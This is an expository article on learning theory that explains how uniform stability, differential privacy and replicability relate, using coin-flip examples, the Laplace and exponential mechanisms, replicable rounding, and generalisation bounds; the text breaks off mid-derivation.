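# Stability, differential privacy and replicability in learning theory: how the three concepts connect

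## What do stability, differential privacy and replicability require?

Algorithmic stability, differential privacy and replicability each limit how much a learning algorithm's output may change when the data change. A learning algorithm is any procedure, possibly randomized, that takes a sample of data and returns an output such as a classifier or an estimate. Stability comes from the study of prediction error, and differential privacy from the protection of databases. Replicability is much newer and is partly a response to scientists' difficulty in repeating one another's findings.

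The three definitions look similar, but an algorithm that satisfies one need not satisfy the others. This is true even for a problem as simple as estimating how often a coin lands heads.

### Samples, tasks and distances

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p. If we record heads as 1 and tails as 0, the coin defines a *distribution* D over {0, 1}, and n independent flips form a *sample* S of size n from D. The learner sees S but not D. The obvious algorithm returns the average of the flips, which is the fraction of heads.

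*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) defines success using a *statistical task*, which is a set of pairs (D, G_D), where D is a possible distribution and G_D is the set of outputs that are good for it. The coin task has one pair for each p, and G_D might contain every number within 0.05 of p. An algorithm solves the task with n examples and failure probability β if, for every pair, its output is in G_D with probability at least 1 − β. The number of examples it needs is its *sample complexity*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n flips misses p by more than α with probability at most 2e^(−2nα²). With 1,000 flips, it therefore misses p by more than 0.05 with probability at most about 1.3%.

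Much of the theory concerns a richer task, *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"). Each example is now a point x with a label, 0 or 1, and the algorithm has to return a classifier that labels new points. For example, x might be a temperature and the label might record whether a substance melted. A natural class of classifiers is the thresholds, which answer 1 if x is at least some value t and 0 otherwise. In the *realizable* setting, some threshold labels every point correctly, and the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − β, a classifier that errs on at most a fraction α of new points. In the *agnostic* setting, there may be no perfect threshold, and the classifier's error rate only has to be within α of the best threshold's. If a faulty instrument flips 10% of the labels at random, the best threshold has an error rate of 10%, and the learner's classifier may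 have an error rate of up to 10% plus α.

How many examples this takes depends on the *VC dimension* of the class (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label a single point either way. Given two points, no threshold answers 1 on the left one and 0 on the right one, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which answer 1 inside and 0 outside, can handle any two points but can't produce the pattern 1, 0, 1 on three, so theirs is 2. Bun and colleagues quote the bound that makes this number matter. For a class of VC dimension d and a sample of size m, the chance that *any* classifier in the class answers 1 on the sample with a frequency that is off by τ or more from its true frequency is at most

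4(2m)^d · e^(−τ²m/8).

A bound of the same form holds for error rates. When m is large compared with d, the exponential factor makes the bound small, so the classifier that does best on the sample is close to the best overall.

Some of the definitions need a measure of how close two distributions are. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For one flip of a fair coin and one flip of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.1, the difference between their probabilities of heads. For a thousand flips of each, the distance is above 0.99, because more than 550 heads almost never come up with the fair coin and almost always do with the other.

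### Uniform stability

In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) sought to bound generalization error, the error of a learned function on new data, using its error on the training data. Such bounds usually rely on the VC dimension, but that does not help with nearest-neighbour methods, whose class of possible classifiers has infinite VC dimension. Yet these methods are very stable, and each prediction depends on only a few nearby examples. So Bousquet and Elisseeff looked at how the algorithm behaves instead of how many functions it could return.

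Write ℓ(A(S), z) for the loss of the output A(S) on a test point z. An algorithm A has *uniform stability* γ if, for every dataset S, every dataset S′ that replaces one example of S, and every test point z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ.

Bousquet and Elisseeff define uniform stability for removing an example. Their constant doubles when an example is replaced instead, because the original and modified datasets are each compared with the dataset that lacks the example. They call an algorithm stable when the constant shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size. They also define weaker versions that average over samples or over test points, whereas the uniform version must hold for every sample and every test point.

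For the coin, let the loss be |y − z|, the distance between the estimate y and a flip z. Replacing one of the n flips changes the average, and therefore the loss, by at most 1/n. With 1,000 flips, γ is 0.001, so the plain average is very stable by this measure.

### Differential privacy

Now suppose the 1,000 flips are 1,000 people's private answers to a yes-or-no question. If someone publishes the exact average, an attacker who knows 999 of the answers can work out the last one. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives an example with salaries. A company with 25 employees announces that their average salary is $500,000. It then hires a 26th, Rick, and updates the figure to $505,000. Neither average alone reveals Rick's salary, but together they show that he earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000.

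To rule this out, differential privacy aims to make the results of an analysis nearly independent of any one person's participation. Forbidding anyone to learn anything about Rick would be too strict, as Dwork and Roth (2013) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. A medical study may show that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen whether or not that smoker took part.

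Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave this aim its mathematical form in 2006. Two datasets are *neighbours* if they differ in one record. In the form now standard, a randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-*differentially private* if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set O of outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices; the datasets are fixed and can be arbitrary. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. Privacy is "pure" when δ = 0 and "approximate" otherwise. The 2006 paper defines only the pure version, under the name ε-indistinguishability. The journal version (Dwork and colleagues, 2017) uses the name "differential privacy" and lets neighbouring datasets differ by the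 addition or removal of one record. Replacing a record is a removal plus an addition, so switching to the replacement convention doubles ε.

Differential privacy compares probabilities by their ratio because a small total variation distance does not guarantee privacy. Dwork and colleagues show this with an algorithm that picks one of the n records at random and publishes it in full. If S and S′ differ in one record, the output distributions are at distance only 1/n, because the changed record matters only when the algorithm picks it. Yet every run makes somebody's data public. The pure definition rejects this algorithm because it can return some outputs on S that it can never return on S′. The approximate definition allows it if δ is at least 1/n, even with ε = 0, so δ must be far below 1/n to give meaningful privacy.

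The exact average satisfies the definition only if δ is 1, and every algorithm satisfies it then. If a dataset S has 500 heads, its neighbour S′ has 501, and O contains only the number 0.5, the left-hand side of the inequality is 1 and the right-hand side is δ.

A similar argument shows that any useful private algorithm must be random, whether or not it computes an average. Suppose A is deterministic and private for some δ below 1. If A returned different outputs on two neighbours S and S′, the set O = {A(S)} would again give 1 ≤ δ, which is false. So A returns the same output on any two neighbours. We can turn any dataset S of n records into any other dataset T of n records by replacing one record at a time. Each replacement gives a neighbour, so the output never changes. Hence A(S) = A(T), and A ignores its data. In the coin example, a deterministic private estimator would have to give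 the same estimate for 1,000 tails as for 1,000 heads.

The same walk shows that ε can't be too small. With pure privacy, each step changes the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so k steps change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). (With a δ, Bun and colleagues give the guarantee for k changed records as kε and δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).) If ε is 0.0001 and n is 1,000, the probabilities of any outcome under all tails and all heads are within a factor of 1.11 of each other. Dwork and colleagues note that this makes privacy different from most of cryptography, where designers can make leakage negligible. In differential privacy, ε has to be at least of the order of 1/n for the output to give any useful statistic about the data.

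### The Laplace and exponential mechanisms

How much randomness is enough? For a numerical function f, it depends on the *sensitivity* Δ, the most that f can change between neighbours. (If f returns a vector, add up the absolute changes in its coordinates.) The *Laplace mechanism*, from the same 2006 paper, returns

A(S) = f(S) + Y, where Y has density (1/2λ) · e^(−|y|/λ) and λ = Δ/ε,

with separate noise for each coordinate of a vector. The proof takes two lines. The density of the output at a point t is the density of the noise at t − f(S) for one dataset and at t − f(S′) for its neighbour. Those two points are at most Δ apart, and over a distance Δ the noise density changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/λ) = e^ε. So the mechanism is purely ε-private.

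The average of n flips has sensitivity 1/n. With 1,000 flips and ε = 0.5, the noise has scale λ = 0.002 and standard deviation √2 · λ, or about 0.003. (The 2006 paper mistakenly gives the standard deviation as λ.) The average of 1,000 flips of a fair coin varies around p with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the noise adds little to the error. One could equally add noise of scale 1/ε = 2 to the number of heads, whatever n is, and then divide by n. The result is just as private, because processing a private output without going back to the data cannot weaken the guarantee.

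Sensitivity can be small even when the output is large. A histogram, for example, counts the records in each bin. Changing one record can move it from one bin to another, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sensitivity is 2 however many bins there are.

Adding noise makes no sense when the output is a classifier or an item from a list. The *exponential mechanism*, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, covers such cases. It needs a score g(S, y) that measures how good the output y is for the dataset S, and that changes by at most Δ between neighbours. It then picks y at random with

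Pr[A(S) = y] proportional to exp(ε · g(S, y) / 2Δ).

Good outputs are exponentially more likely than bad ones, but no output is impossible. Changing one record changes each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and changes the sum of all the weights, by which the mechanism divides, by at most the same factor. The probability of each output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is why the formula contains a 2. According to Bun and colleagues, when the mechanism chooses from a list L of candidates, the score of the chosen one falls short of the best score by 2Δ(ln|L| + a)/ε or more with probability at most e^(−a).

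For the coin, let the candidates be 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, and let the score be minus the distance from the average. The sensitivity is again 1/n. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, each extra 0.01 of distance from the average makes a candidate about 12 times less likely to be chosen. The bound with a = 3 guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, the chosen candidate's distance from the average exceeds the best candidate's by less than 0.031. The bound depends on the list's length only through its logarithm, so a list a thousand times as long would add less than 0.03 to that figure.

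### Replicability

Two laboratories now study the same coin, and each makes its own 1,000 flips. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, had this kind of situation in mind. They cite a report that the biotechnology company Amgen could replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies in haematology and oncology, and a survey in which 70% of researchers had tried and failed to replicate somebody else's finding. Most remedies concern how scientists collect and report results. Impagliazzo and colleagues asked for a property of the algorithm itself. An algorithm A is ρ-*replicable* if, for every distribution D,

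Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from D and r stands for the random bits that A uses. Both runs use the same r. In practice the first laboratory would publish its random seed along with its method, and the second would run the method on new data with that seed. The outputs have to be identical, to the last decimal place.

The 2022 paper calls this property reproducibility. Bun and colleagues renamed it replicability because, under the Association for Computing Machinery's guidance, "reproducibility" means getting similar results from the *same* data. While working on privacy, Badih Ghazi, Ravi Kumar and Pasin Manurangsi independently developed essentially the same property and named it pseudo-global stability.

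A second definition of replicability is often more convenient in proofs. Call the random bits r η-*good* for D if there is one canonical output z_r that A returns with those bits on at least a fraction 1 − η of samples. Then A is (η, ν)-replicable if, for every D, the bits are η-good with probability at least 1 − ν. The canonical output may depend on r, so changing the published seed may change the answer. Each definition implies the other, with a polynomial loss in the parameters. A ρ-replicable algorithm is (ρ/ν, ν)-replicable for any ν ≥ ρ, so taking ν = √ρ makes both parameters √ρ. Conversely, two runs of an (η, ν)-replicable algorithm with the same bits can disagree only if the bits are not η-good or at least one run misses the canonical output, so the algorithm is (2η + ν)-replicable.

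The plain average rarely gives the same output on two samples. Two sets of n flips of a fair coin contain the same number of heads with probability about 1/√(πn), which is 1.8% for n = 1,000. More data brings the two averages closer together but makes exact agreement less likely. With a million flips in each set, they coincide less than 0.1% of the time.

The Laplace mechanism does not help either. Since the two laboratories share their random bits, they add the same noise, and their outputs differ whenever their averages do. If each drew its own noise, their outputs would practically never agree. The noise hides the contribution of one record, which moves the average by 0.001, but it does not remove the gap between the averages of two fresh samples, which has a standard deviation of about 0.022. Using the shared randomness for rounding works, because nearby averages then usually round to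 the same value.

### Global stability

One more definition belongs here. Differential privacy turned out to have a close connection with online learning, where a learner makes predictions one at a time and finds out after each whether it was right. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, proved that an approximately private algorithm can learn every class with a finite Littlestone dimension, the number that governs online learning. As a stepping stone they needed an algorithm that keeps coming back to one particular output. An algorithm is (n, η)-*globally stable* for a distribution D if there is some output h with

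Pr[A(S) = h] ≥ η

over fresh samples S of size n. There are no shared random bits. On the other hand η can be quite small, and often is. Any algorithm that chooses from a finite list of K outputs has global stability at least 1/K for free, because some output must come up that often.

For 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the most likely value of the plain average is 0.5, which comes up 2.5% of the time, and that share falls towards zero as n grows. Rounding the average to the nearest tenth gives 0.5 on almost every sample from a fair coin. If p is 0.55, however, it gives 0.5 about half the time and 0.6 the other half. So η is about one half in the worst case, which would be more than enough for Bun, Livni and Moran's purposes, but two laboratories flipping the second coin would still disagree about half the time.

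### What changes, and what must stay close

The definitions differ in how much of the data may change, what has to stay close when it does, and whether the guarantee covers every dataset or only random samples.

| Property | What changes | What must stay close | Which data | The average of 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | One record | The loss on every test point | Every dataset | Satisfies it with γ = 0.001 |
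| Differential privacy | One record | The distribution of outputs | Every dataset | Fails for every δ below 1 |
| Replicability | The whole sample | The output itself, given the same random bits | Random samples from one distribution | Two runs agree 1.8% of the time (fair coin) |
| Global stability | The whole sample | The output itself, with probability η | Random samples from one distribution | η = 2.5% (fair coin) |

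Bun, Livni and Moran describe the difference in the second column as local versus global. Privacy and uniform stability concern small changes to a dataset, while global stability concerns redrawing the whole dataset. Perfect generalization and max-information, two properties from the study of data reuse, fill a gap in the table. Like global stability, they allow for a whole new sample, but they constrain probability distributions instead of requiring identical outputs.

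Neither privacy nor replicability implies the other. Impagliazzo and colleagues call replicability weaker than privacy in one respect, since it covers only samples from a common distribution, and stronger in another, since those samples may differ in every record. The noisy average is private but not replicable. An algorithm can also be replicable but not private. Suppose we modify any replicable estimator for the coin so that it returns 7 whenever the 1,000 flips strictly alternate, starting with heads. No coin produces that sequence with probability above 2^(−1000), so the new rule has a negligible effect on accuracy and on how often two runs agree. But changing a single record of the alternating dataset moves the output from 7 to an ordinary estimate, so the algorithm is not private for any sensible δ, and it isn't uniformly stable either.

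Because replicability only concerns random samples, anyone who can draw fresh samples can test it by repeatedly running the algorithm on two of them with the same random bits and counting how often the outputs match. Differential privacy has no comparable test, because it must hold for every possible dataset. Impagliazzo and colleagues cite results showing that an auditor who can only run an algorithm cannot feasibly verify that it is differentially private.

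An algorithm can be differentially private or replicable without being both, so Bun and colleagues link the two properties through the tasks that algorithms solve. They show how to convert a private algorithm for a task into a different algorithm that solves the same task replicably but uses more data.

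## How can an algorithm return the same answer on new data?

Rounding to a fixed grid, such as the nearest tenth, usually gives two laboratories the same answer, but they can disagree when p is on a rounding boundary like 0.55, however many times they flip the coin. Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore shift the grid by a random amount, which both laboratories take from their shared random bits. For any given coin, p is then close to a boundary for only a small fraction of the possible shifts.

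### Rounding to a random grid

Both laboratories divide the line into the same cells of width w, with the first boundary at a random offset between 0 and w. Each laboratory computes its average and returns the midpoint of the cell that contains it. Suppose both averages are within τ of p. Then they differ by at most 2τ. Any stretch of length w contains one boundary, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it, so a boundary separates the two averages with probability at most 2τ/w. Returning the midpoint adds at most w/2 to the error, so each answer is within τ + w/2 of p.

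Suppose w = 0.08, τ = 0.004 and the coin is fair. An offset of 0.03 puts boundaries at 0.43 and 0.51, so averages of 0.498 and 0.503 fall in the same cell and both laboratories return 0.47. An offset of 0.02 puts a boundary at 0.5, so the same averages give different answers. Only offsets within 0.004 of 0.02 cause this problem, and they make up 10% of all offsets. The other 90% are good seeds, each with one canonical output. The error is at most 0.044 for every offset.

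By Hoeffding's inequality, n ≥ ln(400)/(2 · 0.004²), or about 187,000 flips, is enough for the average to be within 0.004 of p, except with probability at most 0.005. Including the chance that either laboratory's average falls outside that range, the two laboratories disagree with probability at most 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. A laboratory that only wanted to estimate p to within 0.05, with the same failure probability of 0.005, would need about 1,200 flips.

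This calculation overestimates how often the laboratories would disagree. For given averages, the chance that a boundary separates them is the distance between them divided by w. With 187,000 flips of a fair coin, that distance is only about 0.0013 on average, so the laboratories would disagree about 1.6% of the time.

For the general cost, let α be the permitted error and β the failure probability of one run. We need τ + w/2 = α and 2τ/w = ρ − 2β, which gives

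τ = α(ρ − 2β)/(1 + ρ − 2β).

Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln(2/β)/(2τ²) examples are enough. With β = ρ/4, that is at most 8 ln(8/ρ)/(α²ρ²). Estimating p without replicability takes about 1/α² examples, so replicability multiplies the number needed by about 1/ρ².

No rounding scheme can avoid this in the worst case. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove it for the easier problem of deciding whether p is at most 1/2 − α or at least 1/2 + α. With the shared bits fixed, the probability that the algorithm answers "high" rises continuously from near 0 to near 1 as p goes from the lower value to the higher. At some p in between, that probability is one half, so two runs disagree half the time. Since n flips can't reliably distinguish coins whose biases differ by less than about 1/√n, disagreement stays common in a band of about that width around this p. A p chosen at random from the range between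 the two values, which has length 2α, lands in the band with probability of order 1/(α√n). For that probability to be at most ρ, n must be at least of order 1/(α²ρ²).

The laboratory can use fewer flips on average if it may decide when to stop. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2024) reduced the expected number of flips to order 1/(α²ρ), up to logarithmic factors, in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics*. If the nearest boundary is at distance x from p, the laboratory needs about 1/x² flips to tell which side p is on. Most random boundaries are far from p, so most runs can stop early, and only those with a boundary very close to p need the full 1/(α²ρ²) flips.

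Hopkins and colleagues also show that testing a scientific hypothesis is a coin problem of this kind. Suppose a team repeats an experiment many times and records whether each p-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect, this happens 5% of the time. If there is an effect, it might happen at least 30% of the time. The team has to decide which is the case, and two teams that use the same randomly chosen cut-off between 5% and 30% will usually reach the same conclusion.

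### From one average to many algorithms

The coin's bias is the average of a function that equals 1 on heads and 0 on tails. A *statistical query* is a request for the average of a function φ over the distribution, where φ takes values between 0 and 1 and the answer may be off by a stated tolerance. For example, if φ is 1 when a classifier mislabels an example and 0 otherwise, the average is the classifier's error rate. Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in 1993 to study algorithms that learn only from such answers, without seeing individual examples.

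Rounding makes any algorithm of this type replicable. If the algorithm makes k queries, we can answer each by random rounding with replicability parameter ρ/k and use the shared bits for any other random choices. When the first answers agree across two runs, both runs make the same second query, even if that query depends on the first answer. The same reasoning applies to each later query, so all k answers, and therefore the outputs, agree with probability at least 1 − ρ.

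Because ρ/k replaces ρ, each query costs about k² times as much as a single query would. Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Composition*, reduced this factor to about k, up to logarithms, for problems fixed in advance. They also proved that k² is unavoidable when an adversary chooses each new problem and its distribution after seeing the earlier answers. (Rounding many coordinates together raises geometric problems of its own, which belong with the costs in high dimension.)

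Algorithms that use only statistical queries can't efficiently learn some classes, of which parity functions are the standard example. Even finding a common value in a data set can take many queries.

### Finding heavy hitters

A *heavy hitter* is a value that occurs with at least a given probability v. Suppose a shop wants to list the products that each make up roughly 10% or more of its sales. It will accept any list that contains every product above 12% and no product below 8%, so v = 0.1 and the slack is ε = 0.02.

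If all sales are of one unknown product, a single example reveals it. Statistical queries would have to narrow down the possibilities, and Impagliazzo and colleagues show that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of products. Their replicable algorithm looks at the examples instead:

1. Draw Q = ln(6/(ρ(v − ε)))/(v − ε) examples and list every value that occurs among them.
2. Draw a fresh, larger sample and find the fraction of it that each listed value makes up.
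3. Use the shared bits to choose a cut-off uniformly between v − ε and v + ε, and return the listed values whose fractions are at least the cut-off.

With ρ = 0.1, the first step needs 83 sales. A product with an 8% share has about a 0.1% chance of not appearing in any of them. At most 12 products can have shares that large, so the list very probably contains them all. The two runs' lists will also contain different rare products, but the third step removes these because they fall below every possible cut-off.

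The cut-off has to be random for the same reason as the grid. With a fixed cut-off of 10%, a product with a share of exactly 10% would appear in about half of all runs. With a shared random cut-off, the runs disagree only if the cut-off lands very close to some product's true share. The second step must estimate the shares precisely enough to make this unlikely across all candidates combined, so Impagliazzo and colleagues estimate each share to within ρε/(3Q).

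This precision takes a lot of data. Their formula requires more than 700 billion sales in the shop example, and in general the requirement grows as 1/(ρ²ε²(v − ε)²), up to logarithms. *Replicable Clustering* (2023) reduces it by a factor of about 1/(v − ε) with a better analysis. The chance that the cut-off separates two runs depends on the *sum* of the estimation errors, and keeping that sum small takes less data than making every error as small as the worst case would require. For the same shop, with a failure probability of 3%, the new formula gives about 2.6 billion sales. The proofs need samples this large, but a real shop's lists would probably match with far fewer sales.

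### Learning from a finite class

Now suppose the output is a classifier from a finite class H. Returning the one with the lowest training error is not replicable. Say the two best classifiers in H both have a true error rate of 10% but err on different examples. Which one does better on a particular sample is random, so two runs choose different ones about half the time, even with more data. In the realizable setting, many classifiers often tie by making no mistakes on the sample. Choosing the first of them in a fixed order doesn't solve the problem, because a different sample leaves a different set of classifiers tied.

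One remedy is to estimate every classifier's error rate by random rounding, with parameter ρ/|H|, and then pick the classifier with the lowest rounded rate. All the rounded rates agree across runs with probability at least 1 − ρ, so the choice agrees too. But the number of examples grows with |H|². *Replicable Clustering* considers the same approach for k-means, which places k centres so that data points are close to their nearest centre on average. Restricting the centres to a fine grid makes the number of choices finite, but the number of examples then contains the factor (9/α)^(2kd) in d dimensions. For three centres in the plane and α = 0.1, this factor is above 10²³.

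Bun and colleagues found a much cheaper method for finite classes. It doesn't need the best classifier, only one within α of it:

1. Compute the training error of every classifier in H.
2. Find a starting value between the best true error rate and α/2 above it, using random rounding so that both runs get the same value. (In the realizable setting, start from 0.)
3. With the shared bits, choose an error cut-off at random from a list of evenly spaced values in the next α/4 or so.
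4. Shuffle H with the shared bits, and return the first classifier in this order whose training error is at most the cut-off.

Whether the two runs agree depends on the first classifier in the shuffled order that passes the cut-off in at least one of them. If it passes in both, both runs return it. Otherwise, they return different classifiers. Every classifier that passes in at least one run is equally likely to be this first one, so the probability of disagreement is the number that pass in exactly one run divided by the number that pass in at least one. If 40 classifiers pass in at least one run and 38 of them pass in both, the runs disagree with probability 2/40, or 5%.

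It remains to show that H₁ and H₂ usually overlap this much. They may not if the cut-off is bad, meaning that many classifiers have true error rates near it compared with the number safely below it. Few cut-offs can be bad, because the number of classifiers below the cut-off grows by a noticeable fraction each time the cut-off moves up past a bad one, and that number starts at 1 or more and can't exceed |H|. In a class of 1,000, for example, it can double fewer than ten times. Bun and colleagues count growth by a fraction of about ρ/30 as noticeable, so the number of bad cut-offs is at most of order log|H|/ρ. If the list has on the order of log|H|/ρ² cut-offs, only a fraction of order ρ are bad.

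The cut-offs are then spaced on the order of αρ²/log|H| apart, and the sample must be large enough to estimate error rates to about that precision. In the agnostic setting, that takes about log²|H|/(α²ρ⁴) examples, ignoring smaller factors.

The heavy-hitters algorithm improves the dependence on ρ. Bun and colleagues fix the learner's replicability parameter at 0.01, draw on the order of log(1/ρ) seeds, and run the learner with each seed on many fresh samples. At least one seed is very likely to produce the same classifier in at least 90% of its runs. That classifier is a heavy hitter among the outputs, so the heavy-hitters algorithm can find it replicably. The total number of samples falls to about log²|H|/(α²ρ²), up to logarithmic factors in ρ and the failure probability.

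In the realizable setting, the required sample size grows only as 1/α, where α is the permitted error. The relevant classifiers here have true error rates of order α, and small error rates are easier to estimate. Over n examples, the training error of a classifier with true error rate α fluctuates by about √(α/n), compared with about 1/√n for a classifier that is often wrong. Halving α therefore doubles the required sample size instead of quadrupling it. Ordinary PAC learning has the same dependence on α.

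The square on log|H| may be unnecessary in the realizable setting. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* that some classes need about (log|H|)^(3/2)/α examples, compared with log|H|/α without replicability. Their example has d circles of points, and each classifier labels half of each circle 1. Turning each half-circle by at most one point changes few labels, so a small sample seldom reveals the difference and the learner usually has to give both classifiers the same canonical output. A chain of these small turns leads to two very different classifiers that share an output, which can't be accurate for both. Larsen and colleagues also found an algorithm that nearly matches the bound for these classes. They don't know whether the right exponent for finite classes in general is 3/2 or 2.

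### Making wrong answers rare

A perfectly replicable answer can still be wrong, and for some uses the failure probability β has to be far below ρ. In the original bounds, log(1/β) multiplies a term that already contains 1/ρ². Banihashem and colleagues separate the two requirements by running the replicable algorithm with half the permitted error and a failure probability of about ρ, then testing its answer on fresh data. If the answer fails the test, they return the answer of a non-replicable algorithm instead.

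The error target is stricter than α because no test can sharply separate an error just below α from one just above it. An answer with error at most α/2 passes the test by a clear margin in both runs, so the fallback seldom disturbs replicability. The algorithm returns a wrong answer only if the test or the fallback fails, and making those failures rare is no harder than it is in ordinary statistics.

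| Task | Cost of replicability | Added cost of failure probability β |
|---|---|---|
| One statistical query | log(1/ρ)/(α²ρ²) | log(1/β)/α² |
| Heavy hitters | 1/(vε²ρ²), up to logarithms | log(1/β)/ε², up to logarithms |
| Finite class, realizable | (log²\|H\| + log(1/ρ)) · log³(1/ρ)/(αρ²) | log(1/β)/α |

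## Why do stable and private algorithms generalise, even when data are reused?

A learning algorithm's output usually has a lower loss on the training sample than on new data, because the algorithm fitted it to that sample. The *generalisation gap* is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training sample. If the output would have been almost the same without a given training example, that example tests it nearly as well as a new one, so the gap should be small.

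### Swapping one example

Let S = (z₁, ..., zₙ) be the sample and z′ a fresh example, and write Sⁱ for the sample with z′ in place of zᵢ. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them changes no expectation:

E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) = E ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′).

The left-hand side is the expected training loss on example i. The expected test loss is E ℓ(A(S), z′). The difference between the two is therefore

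E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)],

which compares the outputs for two neighbouring datasets on the same test point. Uniform stability makes this at most γ in absolute value. Averaging over i shows that the expected gap is at most γ too. Bousquet and Elisseeff build their bounds on this argument.

For the average of 1,000 coin flips with loss |y − z|, γ is 0.001. The exact expected gap is 2p(1 − p)/n, which for a fair coin is 0.0005, half the bound.

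### From the average sample to almost every sample

A small expected generalisation gap does not rule out large gaps on individual samples, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. Large gaps matter most when somebody runs an algorithm many times, for example to try different settings and keep the version with the lowest training error, because the version they keep may be one with an unusually large gap.

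Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality. If replacing one of n independent examples changes a quantity by at most c, the quantity exceeds its mean by more than c√(n ln(1/β)/2) with probability at most β. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing an example changes the gap by at most 2γ + 1/n. The test loss and the training loss can each move by γ, and the replaced example's own loss counts for 1/n. So, with probability at least 1 − β,

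gap ≤ γ + (2γ + 1/n) · √(n ln(1/β)/2).

If γ is of order 1/n, this bound is of order 1/√n, the same order as the error in estimating the loss of a classifier chosen in advance. But many useful algorithms are less stable. A common method for convex losses minimises the training loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the size of the weights w. Its uniform stability is of order 1/(λn), so a larger λ makes it more stable but worsens the fit. The best compromise has λ and γ both of order 1/√n. With γ = 1/√n and β = 1%, the bound is about 3 for every n, so it gives no information about a loss that never exceeds 1.

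Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the stability term from order γ√n to √γ with a technique from privacy research. In their proof, they run the algorithm on many independent samples and use the exponential mechanism to pick a run whose gap is close to the largest. This choice is stable, so by the swapping argument even the chosen run has a small gap on average, which means that large gaps must be rare.

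A year later Feldman and Vondrák, in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), found a simpler proof of the √γ bound. They bounded the gap using only m of the n examples, which gives γ√m + 1/√m, and chose m = 1/γ. By repeating this step at about log n scales and trimming extreme values, they made the stability term nearly proportional to γ. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2019), shortened the proof and removed some of the logarithms. Their proof repeatedly halves the sample, and each of the log₂ n levels adds a similar amount to the bound, so one factor of log n remained.

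Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that factor. Up to a constant, the gap is at most

γ log(1/β) + √(log(1/β)/n).

Later in the year, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) extended the result to Hilbert spaces, which are vector spaces with lengths and angles and possibly infinitely many dimensions. The extension covers the gradients used in training as well as the losses. The proof compares the learned loss function with the average loss function over all the samples that the algorithm might have received. The average function does not depend on the actual sample, so ordinary concentration inequalities apply to it and give the 1/√n term. The remainder depends on how much each example j influences the loss on each other example i. The proof treats all these pairs at once instead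 of adding up levels of halving.

| Result | Stability term | Order when γ = 1/√n and β is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n log(1/β)) | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(γ log(1/β)) | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log n · log(n/β) | log²n/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ log n · log(1/β) | log n/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ log(1/β) | 1/√n |

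No bound based on uniform stability alone can improve on the 2026 upper bound, except in the constants. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proved a lower bound of order γ + 1/√n, but only for a constant failure probability. In *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, Dewasurendra (2026) constructed a single stable learner whose generalisation gap reaches the 2026 upper bound, up to a constant, at every failure probability down to about e^(−cn) for some constant c. The learner is artificial and has exponentially many features, so better bounds may hold for particular algorithms, but proving them requires more information about the algorithm than γ.

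The constants in these bounds are large. For n = 100 million, γ = 1/√n = 0.0001 and β = 1%, the 2002 bound is about 3, the 2018 bound 0.29 and the 2026 bound 0.04. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, all three are above 1. Computing γ is also usually intractable for deep neural networks, and analytical bounds on it are vacuous even for small ones, according to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026).

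### Privacy implies uniform stability

A private algorithm is random, so we measure its uniform stability by its expected loss over its own random choices. For a loss between 0 and 1, this expectation is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. For each t, the outputs whose loss exceeds t form a set, and the definition of privacy applies to that set. Integrating over t gives

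E ℓ(A(S), z) ≤ e^ε · E ℓ(A(S′), z) + δ

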